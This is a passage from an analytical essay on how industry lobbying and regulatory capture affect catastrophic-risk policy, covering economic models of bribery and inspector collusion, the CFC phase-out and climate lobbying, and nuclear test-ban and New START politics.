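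Firms may profit from weakening a rule even when blocking it isn't worth the cost. At a = 0.25, blocking the rule costs them exactly as much as they would save. But using the costs in the table above, cutting the rule to half strength lowers W by only $3.5 billion, so the firms pay $875 million to save $1.5 billion. With these numbers, some weakening stays profitable until a reaches about two-thirds.

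All this assumes that officials count every benefit. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the benefit goes to people not yet born, whom officials ignore. They see a rule that costs $2 billion and brings $1 billion in benefits. By their reckoning it lowers W by $1 billion, so they reject it even if the firms pay nothing.

The next table shows the cases in between, for politicians with a = 0.5. If these politicians counted all the benefits, the firms could not afford to buy them off.

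| Benefits officials count ($bn) | Change in W as officials see it ($bn) | Price of blocking the rule ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +8 | 4.0 | Too expensive, so the rule passes |
| 5 | +3 | 1.5 | Firms pay, and the rule fails |
| 3 | +1 | 0.5 | Firms pay, and the rule fails |
| 1 | –1 | none | The rule fails without any payment |

Bribery and short-sightedness are therefore partly substitutes, since either can stop the rule. If officials are short-sighted enough, they will not pass it even without a bribe. Making them more honest would not help, however high the value of a, and a clean record of donations would not show that the public was well protected. In the middle rows, though, short-sightedness makes bribery easier. Officials who ignore half the benefits would still pass the rule if no one bribed them, but the bribe needed to stop them is now small enough for the firms to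 pay.

Doubt has the same effect as short-sightedness. If an official counts all the benefits but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the hazard exists, he will value the rule at $5 billion, and the price of blocking it will fall from $4 billion to $1.5 billion. The ten firms could spend up to $500 million creating that doubt and still break even. If they lowered his estimate to 20%, they would not need to pay him. This may be why the lead and tobacco companies put so much effort into research. Ethyl seems to have had little need to pay officials who sincerely believed there was no evidence of harm.

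Economists estimated a by fitting the model to American trade barriers of 1983, and found that the government gave welfare many times more weight than contributions. At that weight, the firms would be far from able to afford to block the safety rule. *Selling ‘Protection for Sale’* argues that theories of this kind are badly inconsistent with how trade policy works, despite the statistical support claimed for them. But if the high estimates are right, contributions directly buy few bad policies, and short-sightedness and doubt become more important explanations.

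### The price of silence

In Grossman and Helpman's model, the government knows what each policy will do, but a legislature that regulates a dangerous industry usually doesn't. It relies on an agency with the time and expertise to find out, so a company may be able to get what it wants by influencing only the agency.

Laffont and Tirole modelled this in a 1991 journal article. Their model has a legislature (Congress), an agency and a firm. The firm knows whether its costs are high or low, and if they are low it can earn extra profit by pretending they are high. The agency sometimes discovers the truth. It can then prove it to Congress or claim to have found nothing, but it can't invent evidence. The firm may pay the agency to keep quiet.

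Laffont and Tirole consider outright bribes possible but uncommon. They put more weight on officials' hopes of a later job with the firm, and also mention friendships, the firm not criticising the agency in public, and donations to the politicians who oversee it. All of these are inefficient ways to pay an official, because the firm risks prosecution or has to hire someone it doesn't need. It must therefore spend more than a dollar to give her something she values at a dollar.

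The same reasoning applies to a hidden hazard. Suppose a company stores a toxic gas and an inspector discovers that a tank could rupture. If she reports it, the company will have to spend $60 million on repairs, so it will pay up to $60 million for her silence. If each dollar of benefit to her costs the company three dollars, she can gain at most $20 million by keeping quiet.

If her salary is the same whatever she reports, the company can outbid the legislature with a small fraction of that sum. To keep her honest, the legislature has to reward her for reporting the hazard, and the reward must be at least $20 million. In general, if S is what silence is worth to the firm, k is what the firm must spend to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit, and R is the agency's reward for reporting, collusion fails when

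k × R ≥ S, or equivalently R ≥ S / k.

The legislature would rarely have to pay the $20 million reward. If one plant in ten has such a tank and inspectors find half of them, the expected cost is $1 million per plant. Even so, no legislature is likely to offer one inspector so much, but the condition also shows what else would work.

The legislature can raise k by prosecuting bribery or restricting the jobs inspectors may take afterwards. If the company had to spend ten dollars to give the inspector one dollar's worth of benefit, the necessary reward would fall to $6 million. An inspector's conscience also raises k. Laffont and Tirole count an official's concern for public service as part of the cost of paying her off, so for someone truly incorruptible k is infinite and no reward is needed.

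The legislature can also lower S, the response Laffont and Tirole emphasise. In their model, Congress covers more of the firm's costs, so the firm has less to gain by lying about them but also less reason to become efficient. If the government paid half the repair bill for the gas tank, the necessary reward would fall from $20 million to $10 million, but companies would have less reason to build safe tanks. Harsh penalties raise S. If the law closed any plant with a dangerous tank, and closure lost the company $600 million, the necessary reward would be $200 million. A severe law can therefore make a hazard more likely to stay secret, unless the legislature also does something about the inspectors.

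The condition does not include the harm to the public. The company would pay up to $60 million to avoid a $60 million repair whether a rupture would kill ten people or ten million. For a catastrophic hazard this is encouraging in one way, because the reward needed to secure an honest report can be tiny compared with the damage it prevents. But it also means the inspector cannot tell from the company's offer how dangerous the tank is.

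Laffont and Tirole's most unusual finding is that an interest group's power depends on what it wants as well as on what it can pay. The agency can help a group only by hiding information from Congress, so only groups that gain from Congress's ignorance can influence it. In one version of the model, pollution rises with output, and the agency's silence benefits both environmentalists, who want low output, and the firm, which wants its extra profit. When the environmentalists become better organised, the firm's profit rises. In another version, the firm can install equipment that reduces pollution, and the environmentalists want Congress to be informed so that it will require more of this equipment. They then have no influence over the agency, and neither do people who live near the gas tank, because they gain nothing by paying it to hide information.

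Laffont and Tirole's model generously assumes that Congress serves the public faithfully, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". It also assumes that the inspector can't fake evidence. A real inspector with $20 million to gain might be tempted to invent hazards, or to threaten to report honest companies.

### Where the theory struggles

Posner thought the economic theory of regulation was the best available, but in 1974 he called it "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". Economists could use it to explain favourable rules for small industries, because they organise easily, and for large ones, because they have many votes. If a powerful industry got no favours, they could suggest that it didn't need any. A retrospective in ProMarket, the magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of the core weaknesses in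 Stigler's article.

The main weakness of Stigler's theory for catastrophic risk is that it predicts too much regulation as readily as too little. An industry will seek strict rules if they hurt its rivals more, and weak rules if they don't, and the theory alone is rarely enough to predict which. For example, Dickinson (2026) cites Stigler and Olson in *Law Proofing the Future* to argue that new rules for AI would entrench the largest companies, while most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that the same companies would get rules that were too weak.

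Deregulation was another difficulty for the theory. Stigler's best examples of industries that had bought protection included airlines and trucking. From its creation in 1938 to 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board did not admit a single new major airline. Congress then opened both industries to competition, airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of many protected firms. Yandle attributed this to changed circumstances. Higher fuel prices made the roundabout routes and empty return trips required by regulation more expensive, new technology made old privileges less valuable, and published research drew attention to the costs. He also credited individuals such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board. These explanations are plausible, but they would not have allowed anyone in 1971 to predict deregulation.

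The environmental and safety laws of the same period are harder still to explain. The Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed heavy costs on a few large, well-organised companies to give everyone cleaner air, roughly the opposite of what Olson and Stigler would have predicted. Posner had noticed that the car industry failed to stop rules on safety and emissions, even though its few firms and many employees should have made it ideally placed to influence policy. Stigler accepted that some regulations burden the industries they cover, but he called them exceptional, and his examples were special taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

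Part of the trouble is the assumption that everyone acts out of self-interest. Posner discussed the economist Ronald Coase's suggestion that people may behave better as voters than as buyers and sellers. People who launch a new product can tell themselves that their customers gain more than their competitors lose, but people who vote for a policy that exploits others have no such excuse and may hold back for that reason. The assumption is especially awkward for policies that mainly protect future generations. Taken strictly, it implies that only people who profit from such policies now would support them, but many others do too.

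Posner also objected that the theory, taken to its limit, implies that a society worried about interest groups could not build institutions to resist them. His main example was the courts. Many judges serve for life, hear every kind of case, and don't have to defend their recent decisions to a legislative committee each year to get funding. The history of lead regulation gives him some support, since the courts forced the EPA to decide on its 1973 rule, struck the rule down, and then reinstated it.

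## The ozone layer and the climate: industry opposition that gave way and opposition that held, 1974–2026

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used to cool refrigerators and propel hairspray, were the kind of small group that Olson expected to win. Fewer than six companies dominated the business, and for twelve years they fought to limit its regulation. Then DuPont, the largest, began to support limits, and within two years it had promised to stop making CFCs. Oil and coal companies received a similar warning about the climate at about the same time. Their opposition has lasted much longer, and Congress has never passed a national limit on carbon dioxide.

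### Twelve years of resistance

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Nobody could yet show that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

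According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also joined other companies in giving $3–5 million to academic researchers, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. This promise resembled Kehoe's rule for lead, except that DuPont had said publicly what evidence would change its position and did not control the research.

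Consumers turned away from CFCs before the government restricted them. In 1975 Johnson Wax stopped using CFCs in its spray cans, and other household brands followed. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most aerosols. American CFC consumption halved, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business (Smith 1998). European governments refused to copy the ban, so DuPont's rivals there kept selling CFCs to aerosol makers.

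When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits to other uses, DuPont helped found a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences then lowered the forecast loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, from 16% a few years earlier, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. Maxwell and Briscoe think the industry hardly needed a lobby to prevent further regulation in those years.

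DuPont also stopped paying for research on substitutes. It had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were all too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. Accounts of its spending differ widely. Smith gives $3–4 million a year, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. Ending the research was an ordinary business decision, but it also helped DuPont's case to regulators that no good substitute existed, which was true partly because the company had stopped looking.

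### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to calculate what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September the company announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000.

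Many people at the time suspected that DuPont had dropped its opposition to regulation for the money, and the suspicion is reasonable. CFCs were an old, cheap commodity. The industry had too many factories, real prices had not risen for more than a decade, and in the early 1980s DuPont's CFC business made an after-tax profit of about 3% of sales. Substitutes were difficult to make, so DuPont would have fewer competitors, and it expected to charge five to ten times as much for them. No customer would pay such prices voluntarily, so only governments could create the market. On this account, DuPont was the bootlegger in one of Yandle's alliances, with environmental groups as the Baptists.

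However, profit does not explain the timing very well. A ban in 1980, when DuPont organised the opposition, would also have created a market for substitutes. And the company did not behave as if it had a new product ready to sell. Smith found that its spending on substitutes, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's average for research until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

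Fear of American regulation explains more. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while their European competitors carried on. DuPont had insisted since 1980 that any further controls should be international. The legal threat was real. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* points out that the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 made action on ozone the default even when the science was uncertain. By 1986 the EPA was saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director concluded that strict national rules were coming unless the industry acted first. A treaty would at least bind the Europeans, and DuPont could hope for slower cuts. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

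Scientific evidence made regulation likely in 1986 after years of little progress, although scientists still disagreed about what had caused the ozone hole when governments signed the treaty. The influence of the science on DuPont was clearest in early 1988. In February, some senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and it replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In March, an international panel, with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The economics of refrigerants had not changed in that month. DuPont may have been responding to the regulation it expected the report to provoke, as Maxwell and Briscoe suggest, but the report would still have been the trigger.

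Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the politics, the science and the economic incentives were all necessary. Most plausibly, the ozone hole made American rules likely, the prospect of those rules made a treaty attractive, and the poor profits on CFCs meant DuPont would lose little money by accepting it. The company still did not favour regulation in general, and it went on to oppose limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging chemicals it planned to sell next. It was still making some CFCs in 1995, and said that customers and the US government had asked it to.

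### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon, like DuPont, employed serious atmospheric scientists. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Exxon's scientists built climate models, briefed managers and published papers with academics. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers for every temperature forecast and found 16, made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run.

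They compared each forecast with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16 matched within the margin of error. A forecast can also be wrong because the modeller misjudged future carbon dioxide emissions, which is little evidence of a flaw in the climate model. After they allowed for this, 12 of the 16 matched. On average, the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, the same as independent scientists' models within the uncertainty.

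Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The models Exxon's scientists ran averaged 72%. The forecasts James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Exxon's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 Lee Raymond, chief executive of what was now ExxonMobil, wrote that scientists could not yet say whether burning fossil fuels had caused "any significant global warming". On television in 2005, he mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the earth.

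Two of the three researchers have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, as ExxonMobil's defenders often point out. This matters little for the forecasts, since anyone can compare a 1982 graph with measured temperatures. A bigger limitation is that the accuracy of Exxon's science doesn't establish how much the company delayed policy. Exxon's scientists published in journals, and university and government researchers were reaching the same results with public money, so Exxon did not control the evidence as Ethyl had. Any delay had to come from persuading people to doubt research that was already available, as the tobacco companies had done.

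### The Global Climate Coalition and the vote of 1997

The Global Climate Coalition, founded in 1989, brought together oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations to oppose binding limits on emissions. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote in a draft primer that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied", but the coalition continued to stress doubts about the science in public.

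Its apparent victory came in July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on the first binding cuts. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also binding developing ones over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

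The vote is poor evidence of capture because it was unanimous. Lobbying can explain why a bill falls a few votes short, but it can't easily explain why senators who had campaigned for climate policy all their careers voted the same way as senators from coal states. Trade unions also worried that factories would move to countries without emissions limits. The industry's largest advertising campaign against Kyoto, which told viewers that the treaty was "not global", began that autumn, after the vote. The coalition had been making the same arguments to legislators for years and surely helped to spread them, but the resolution would probably have passed comfortably without it.

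The evidence is slightly better for 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. In notes prepared for a meeting with the coalition that June, the State Department gave the coalition's members part of the credit for the decision. Officials tend to flatter visitors, however, so the notes may overstate the coalition's influence.

The coalition then broke up much as the CFC producers' front had. BP left first, followed by Shell, Ford and General Motors, and the coalition closed in 2002. None of these departures had the effect that DuPont's had. BP was one large oil company among many, and it had no replacement for oil that it could sell to the same customers at a higher price.

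### What lobbying did to the Waxman–Markey bill

The United States came closest to a national climate law in 2009. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, would have cut the emissions it covered to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It relied mainly on cap and trade, in which the government issues a limited number of permits to emit and companies buy and sell them. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 26 June 2009. The Senate abandoned its own version in July 2010 without a vote.

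In a 2019 paper, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much lobbying had hurt the bill's chances. American law requires lobbyists to disclose their spending, so Meng and Rode could see which companies had lobbied on the bill. Lobbying on it totaled more than $700 million, or roughly 14% of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

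The records do not reveal whether a company would have gained or lost from the bill, and a company's public statements may be misleading. Meng and Rode worked this out from two sets of prices. One came from Intrade, a website where people could bet on whether the United States would have a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010. A contract paid a dollar if it did and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 40 cents suggested that traders saw a 40% chance. The other set was the companies' share prices. If p is the chance that the bill becomes law, then

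share price = p × (value with the law) + (1 – p) × (value without it).

Suppose shares in an oil refiner would be worth $100 without the law and $90 with it. They would trade at $97 if the bill had a 30% chance of passing and at $95 if it had a 50% chance. A researcher who doesn't know the $90 figure can still see that the shares fall by $2 whenever the bill's chances rise by 20 points, and can divide $2 by 0.2 to estimate that the law would cost $10 a share. Real share prices move for many other reasons, so the researcher needs many days of data and has to adjust for movements in the rest of the market.

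Companies spent more on lobbying the more they stood to gain or lose. The expected losers included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart, and the expected winners included General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The expected winners as a group spent more than the expected losers, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the University of Chicago institute where Rode works. An alliance of bootleggers and Baptists therefore existed in 2009, but it lost despite outspending its opponents.

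To explain this, Meng and Rode fitted the data to a game-theoretic model of lobbying. In such models, companies spend until another dollar of lobbying would gain them less than a dollar, so the amount they spend for a given stake indicates how much influence they get. In the fitted model, the losers' lobbying was more effective than the winners', with diminishing returns for both, according to emLab's summary, *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*. By the model's estimates, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%.

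Meng and Rode could not tell why firms that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively, but they told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that these firms may have been better at organising, gathering information, or lobbying on related issues. The Senate's rules probably helped them too, because ending debate took 60 votes, so 41 senators could block the bill.

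### How far to trust the $60 billion

The study's best-known figure is a social cost of about $60 billion. An earlier estimate had put the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion in 2018 dollars. Meng and Rode multiplied this by the 13-point fall in the chance of passage, so their result depends on the assumptions behind both numbers.

The $467 billion depends on how much carbon dioxide the law would have kept out of the air and on the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from one more ton. If the harm per ton were half as large, the answer would be $30 billion. The emissions saved are uncertain too. By 2020, cheap natural gas and then the pandemic had cut US emissions by about a fifth from their 2005 level without the law, so most of the law's benefit would have come from its later, stricter limits, if later Congresses had kept them. The figure also seems to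 count only climate damage and not subtract what companies would have spent to cut emissions.

The 13-point figure is less certain. Meng (2016) reports in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost* that only 143 people traded the betting-market contract, for a total of $190,000. The contract covered any cap-and-trade law, although Waxman–Markey and its Senate counterpart were the only serious candidates. Traders' average estimate in that study was 24%, so the 42% seems to come from months when the bill's prospects were better. The model also infers influence from spending, not from observed changes in senators' positions. The lobbying data left out private companies and campaign groups, covering only companies listed on the stock market, which accounted for about 86% of the spending, as McMahon reports in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*.

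Even if every number is right, $60 billion is an average over two possible outcomes. Either lobbying killed the bill and cost the world $467 billion, or the bill would have failed anyway and lobbying did no harm to the climate. By the study's estimates, the bill had a 58% chance of failing with lobbying and a 45% chance without it. Given that the bill did fail, the chance that lobbying made the difference is 13 in 58, or about 22%, assuming lobbying never rescued a bill that would otherwise have failed.

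There were many other causes. Senator Edward Kennedy died in August 2009, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote when a Republican won his seat the following January. President Obama put health care first. The Copenhagen climate talks failed to produce a binding treaty, the Tea Party movement grew, and the country was recovering from a deep recession. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator working on a compromise, withdrew in April 2010. Some of these causes may have overlapped with corporate influence, but at least one, Kennedy's death, was independent of it.

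Doubt about the bill's cost may also have mattered. On 22 June 2009 the conservative Heritage Foundation warned that the bill would reduce national output by an average of $393 billion a year. On the same day, the liberal Center for American Progress published a cost figure of $22 billion for 2020. Meng's 2016 study estimated from share prices that investors expected cutting the last ton of emissions to cost between $5 and $19. That range was in line with estimates from models funded by universities and governments, and well below estimates from models funded by private institutions.

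### Paying the losers to stop objecting

Under cap and trade, a government can auction permits or give some away. Because permits are worth money, companies that receive them free lose less from the law, or even gain, so they have less reason to fight it. In Meng and Rode's model, giving free permits to all the lobbying companies alike raised the bill's chances of passing, and giving more of them to the companies with the most to lose raised its chances further, according to the University of California student newspaper Daily Nexus.

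Free permits can change a company's interests. The Waxman–Markey bill offered them to manufacturers in industries that traded heavily abroad and spent more than 5% of their sales revenue on energy. Meng found that investors expected companies just above the 5% threshold to do better than those just below it if the bill became law, by 7 to 9% of their value.

The drawback is that money the government could have returned to households goes to the companies that did most to oppose the bill. If companies learn that opposition earns permits, more of them will oppose the next one. Meng and Rode accept that the idea could be unpopular and have unintended political effects, but argue that a fairer law that never passes doesn't reduce emissions. In terms of Grossman and Helpman's model, targeted permits reduce the amount that companies harmed by the law would pay to block it.

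### Free riding or domestic conflict?

For a long time, most economists blamed weak climate policy on free riding between countries. In *First-of-its-kind study quantifies the effects of political lobbying* (Fernandez, 2019), Meng calls this a common explanation. If free riding is the main cause, lobbying matters little, and the remedy is a treaty that binds every country.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged this view in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). If fear of free riders were holding governments back, they argued, governments would make their cuts conditional on other countries' and relax them when others cheated. Governments mostly have not done this. When the United States abandoned Kyoto in 2001, the European Union ratified it and started its own carbon market. Aklin and Mildenberger think policy depends instead on conflict within each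 country between groups that would lose from the policy and groups that would gain.

Leah Stokes reached a similar conclusion about American states in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). Many states passed laws requiring utilities to use more renewable energy, but in several of them, utilities and fossil-fuel companies later got the laws weakened or blocked their expansion. Ohio is the most notorious example, because its House Bill 6 of 2019 was bought with bribes. Free riding doesn't easily explain this pattern. A state's share of the global benefit from cutting its emissions is as tiny when it passes the law as when it repeals it, so something else must have changed.

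Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested for something the theory of free riding doesn't predict. The theory predicts that countries will do too little, which they have, but it doesn't require them to watch each other and retaliate. A country may even do more when others do less, because the problem has become worse. This objection is fair, so Europe's persistence after 2001 can't rule out free riding.

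The two explanations also reinforce each other, since free riding can explain why senators valued Waxman–Markey so little and domestic conflict can explain why some of them fought it so hard. The $467 billion of damage from the loss of the law would fall on the whole world. If a tenth of it fell on Americans, a senator who cared only about Americans would count $47 billion, spread over many decades. Ignoring the rest of the damage makes the law much cheaper to block, as ignoring future generations did with the officials in the last section.

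### The endangerment finding

After the bill failed, Obama turned to powers that the EPA already had. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and in December 2009 the agency had found that they endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles and became the basis for most later federal climate rules.

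On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all the vehicle standards that depended on it. On 17 September it published a second rule repealing most of the 2024 carbon limits on power plants. Health and environmental groups challenged both rules in the federal appeals court in Washington, which had not decided either case by early December (Johansson, *GHG Standards Repeal*, 2026). The vehicle case has moved slowly. Watts Up With That?, a website hostile to climate regulation, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that as of mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimated the harm from the extra air pollution under the repeals at about $780 billion, not counting damage to the climate.

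One of the EPA's justifications is that regulating American vehicles would be futile because it would barely affect the world's temperature, which is a legal argument for free riding. The agency first based this on a draft report for which the Department of Energy had chosen five researchers known for their doubts about mainstream climate science. A federal court found that the group had broken transparency laws, and the government disbanded it. The final rule used a new analysis. In July, states, cities and environmental groups asked the appeals court to pause the case while the EPA redid that analysis, because the agency had not disclosed its methods beforehand. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their motion and calls its reasoning "beyond trivial".

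Industry's part in the repeal is hard to determine. The *Washington Post* reported that at a dinner in April 2024 Donald Trump suggested that oil executives raise $1 billion for his campaign, and promised to reverse environmental rules that they disliked. Chris Wright, the energy secretary whose department chose the five researchers, ran an oilfield services company until he took office. But the American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, supported ending the finding only for vehicles and wanted the EPA to keep its authority over fixed sources such as refineries. Power companies also had reason to worry about the repeal. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a climate lawsuit against several of them because Congress had given the job of regulating their emissions to the EPA. That defence becomes weaker if the agency no longer has that job.

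The administration therefore went further than parts of the industry wanted. Conservative lawyers and activists had been trying to overturn the finding since 2009, many of them out of conviction. Oil companies helped pay for the politics that made the repeal possible, but there is no public evidence that they bought this decision.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

A risk-reducing policy was available in both cases. In 1980, governments could have extended the aerosol ban to other uses of CFCs, at some cost, and by 2009 the United States had successfully used cap and trade against acid rain for over a decade. Private interests worked against both policies and left ample records of doing so.

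The answers to the other two questions are less damning than the records suggest. The CFC producers' lobbying probably changed little in the early 1980s, because scientific forecasts had become milder and the White House opposed new rules anyway. After 1986, DuPont's influence helped the treaty. On climate, industry opposition probably did change some decisions, and Meng and Rode's 13 percentage points are the best available measure of its effect on the 2009 bill. But that bill would more likely than not have failed without industry opposition, and the 1997 resolution would almost certainly still have passed. No study has measured how decades of manufactured doubt affected voters and senators before 2009, and that effect could be larger.

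The industries' positions differed in ways that seem to matter more than how hard they lobbied.

| | CFCs in the mid-1980s | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to the main producers | About 2% of DuPont's sales | Most of the sales of an oil or coal company |
| Who could sell the replacement | Mostly the same companies | Mostly other companies |
| Cost to users | A small part of the price of a refrigerator | Fuel and electricity bills |
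| Likely alternative to a treaty | Strict US rules that spared foreign rivals | Usually no national rules |

The treaty's design and national interests also helped. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which discouraged free riding, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that protecting the ozone layer would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if the country acted alone, whereas estimates of the time suggested that Kyoto would cost Americans more than they gained. On this view, American governments followed the national interest in both cases, and the companies had less influence than they appeared to.

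A later episode suggests that the companies did matter. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and car air conditioners, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase them down. As with any climate policy, most of the benefit goes to other countries, so each country had the same temptation to free ride. But this time American chemical companies had newer refrigerants to sell and lobbied for the amendment. The Senate, which had never ratified a treaty with binding limits on carbon dioxide, approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

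## Nuclear test bans and biological weapons inspections, 1977–2026

Arms control treaties need the same two-thirds majority in the US Senate as climate treaties, but much of the opposition to them comes from inside the government. Kemp counts the military-industrial complex among his Agents of Doom, but a weapons laboratory or an air force may be right to resist a treaty on military grounds, even if the treaty would also shrink its budget.

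### The laboratories and Carter's test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and under water, but kept testing underground. Jimmy Carter, who became president in January 1977, wanted to end the underground tests, largely to keep more countries from getting the bomb. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) traces this argument through two decades of declassified documents. Officials never thought a ban would be a guarantee, because a country can build and store crude weapons without testing them. But without a test, a country can't be sure its weapons work, and Carter's arms controllers thought it would not win the full prestige of a nuclear power.

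Leonard (2012), in *Comprehensive Contradiction*, reports that negotiators had agreed on 90–95% of the text by the end of 1977. Carter began to retreat in May 1978. That year he spent almost two hours with Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, had arranged the meeting. After he retired, Agnew told Mulkin in an interview, *The View from San Diego*, "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around." By the autumn of 1978 the United States was proposing a ban that would last only three years, and the three governments never signed one.

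Agnew was not a neutral judge of his own influence, and the only evidence he offered was how many enemies he and Batzel had made on the other side. The armed forces had also objected long before the meeting. According to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980), the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against a ban in March 1977, less than two months after Carter took office.

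But the officers also relied on the laboratories. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records a meeting at which General David Jones said the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban because secret tests would be difficult to detect and because the laboratory directors thought they could not stay confident in the weapons without testing. Jones conceded that the directors had been thinking of a permanent ban, and the participants agreed to ask them about a temporary one. Carter therefore heard the directors' opinion both from them and from the Joint Chiefs.

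A private interest is hard to find here. The University of California ran both laboratories and had no shareholders. Agnew thought presidents listened to him because everyone knew that laboratory staff had "nothing personal to gain". The laboratories had an institutional interest in testing, which was central to their work, but their directors did not always take the more dangerous side. Under President Kennedy, Agnew had successfully pushed, against military opposition, for electronic locks to stop anyone who seized an American warhead from setting it off.

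In August 1978 a group that included Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, and the physicist Richard Garwin disputed the directors' technical judgement, telling Carter that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without nuclear tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and later directors continued to vouch for the stockpile for the next three decades. Their assurances support the group's view, though these directors had supercomputers and giant lasers that Agnew did not.

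A risk-reducing policy was therefore available, and the laboratories probably helped to change Carter's position, but it is much more doubtful that they prevented a treaty. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* mentions both vigorous lobbying by the ban's opponents and doubts that the Senate would ratify it. The Los Angeles Times (1985) blamed a stalemate over whether Britain would accept ten stations on its territory to detect explosions. Relations with Moscow then collapsed, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter could not get even his main arms treaty, SALT II, through the Senate. Bill Clinton signed a permanent test ban in 1996 with lukewarm support from the laboratories at best, and three years later only 48 senators voted for it.

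### Buying votes for New START

In 2010 Barack Obama tried to avoid a repeat of that defeat. That April he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The previous treaty had allowed 2,200. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, who led the Republicans on the issue, wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain the weapons. The administration promised $80 billion over ten years and raised the figure to about $85 billion in November. The directors of the three weapons laboratories then told the Senate they were pleased with the plan.

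The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Approval required 65 votes, and Democrats and their allies supplied only 58, so at least seven Republicans had to vote in favor. Thirteen did, but Kyl still voted against it. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee said he voted for the treaty because it left the country with plenty of warheads and because Obama had committed to the $85 billion plan. The plan included a new uranium building at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee.

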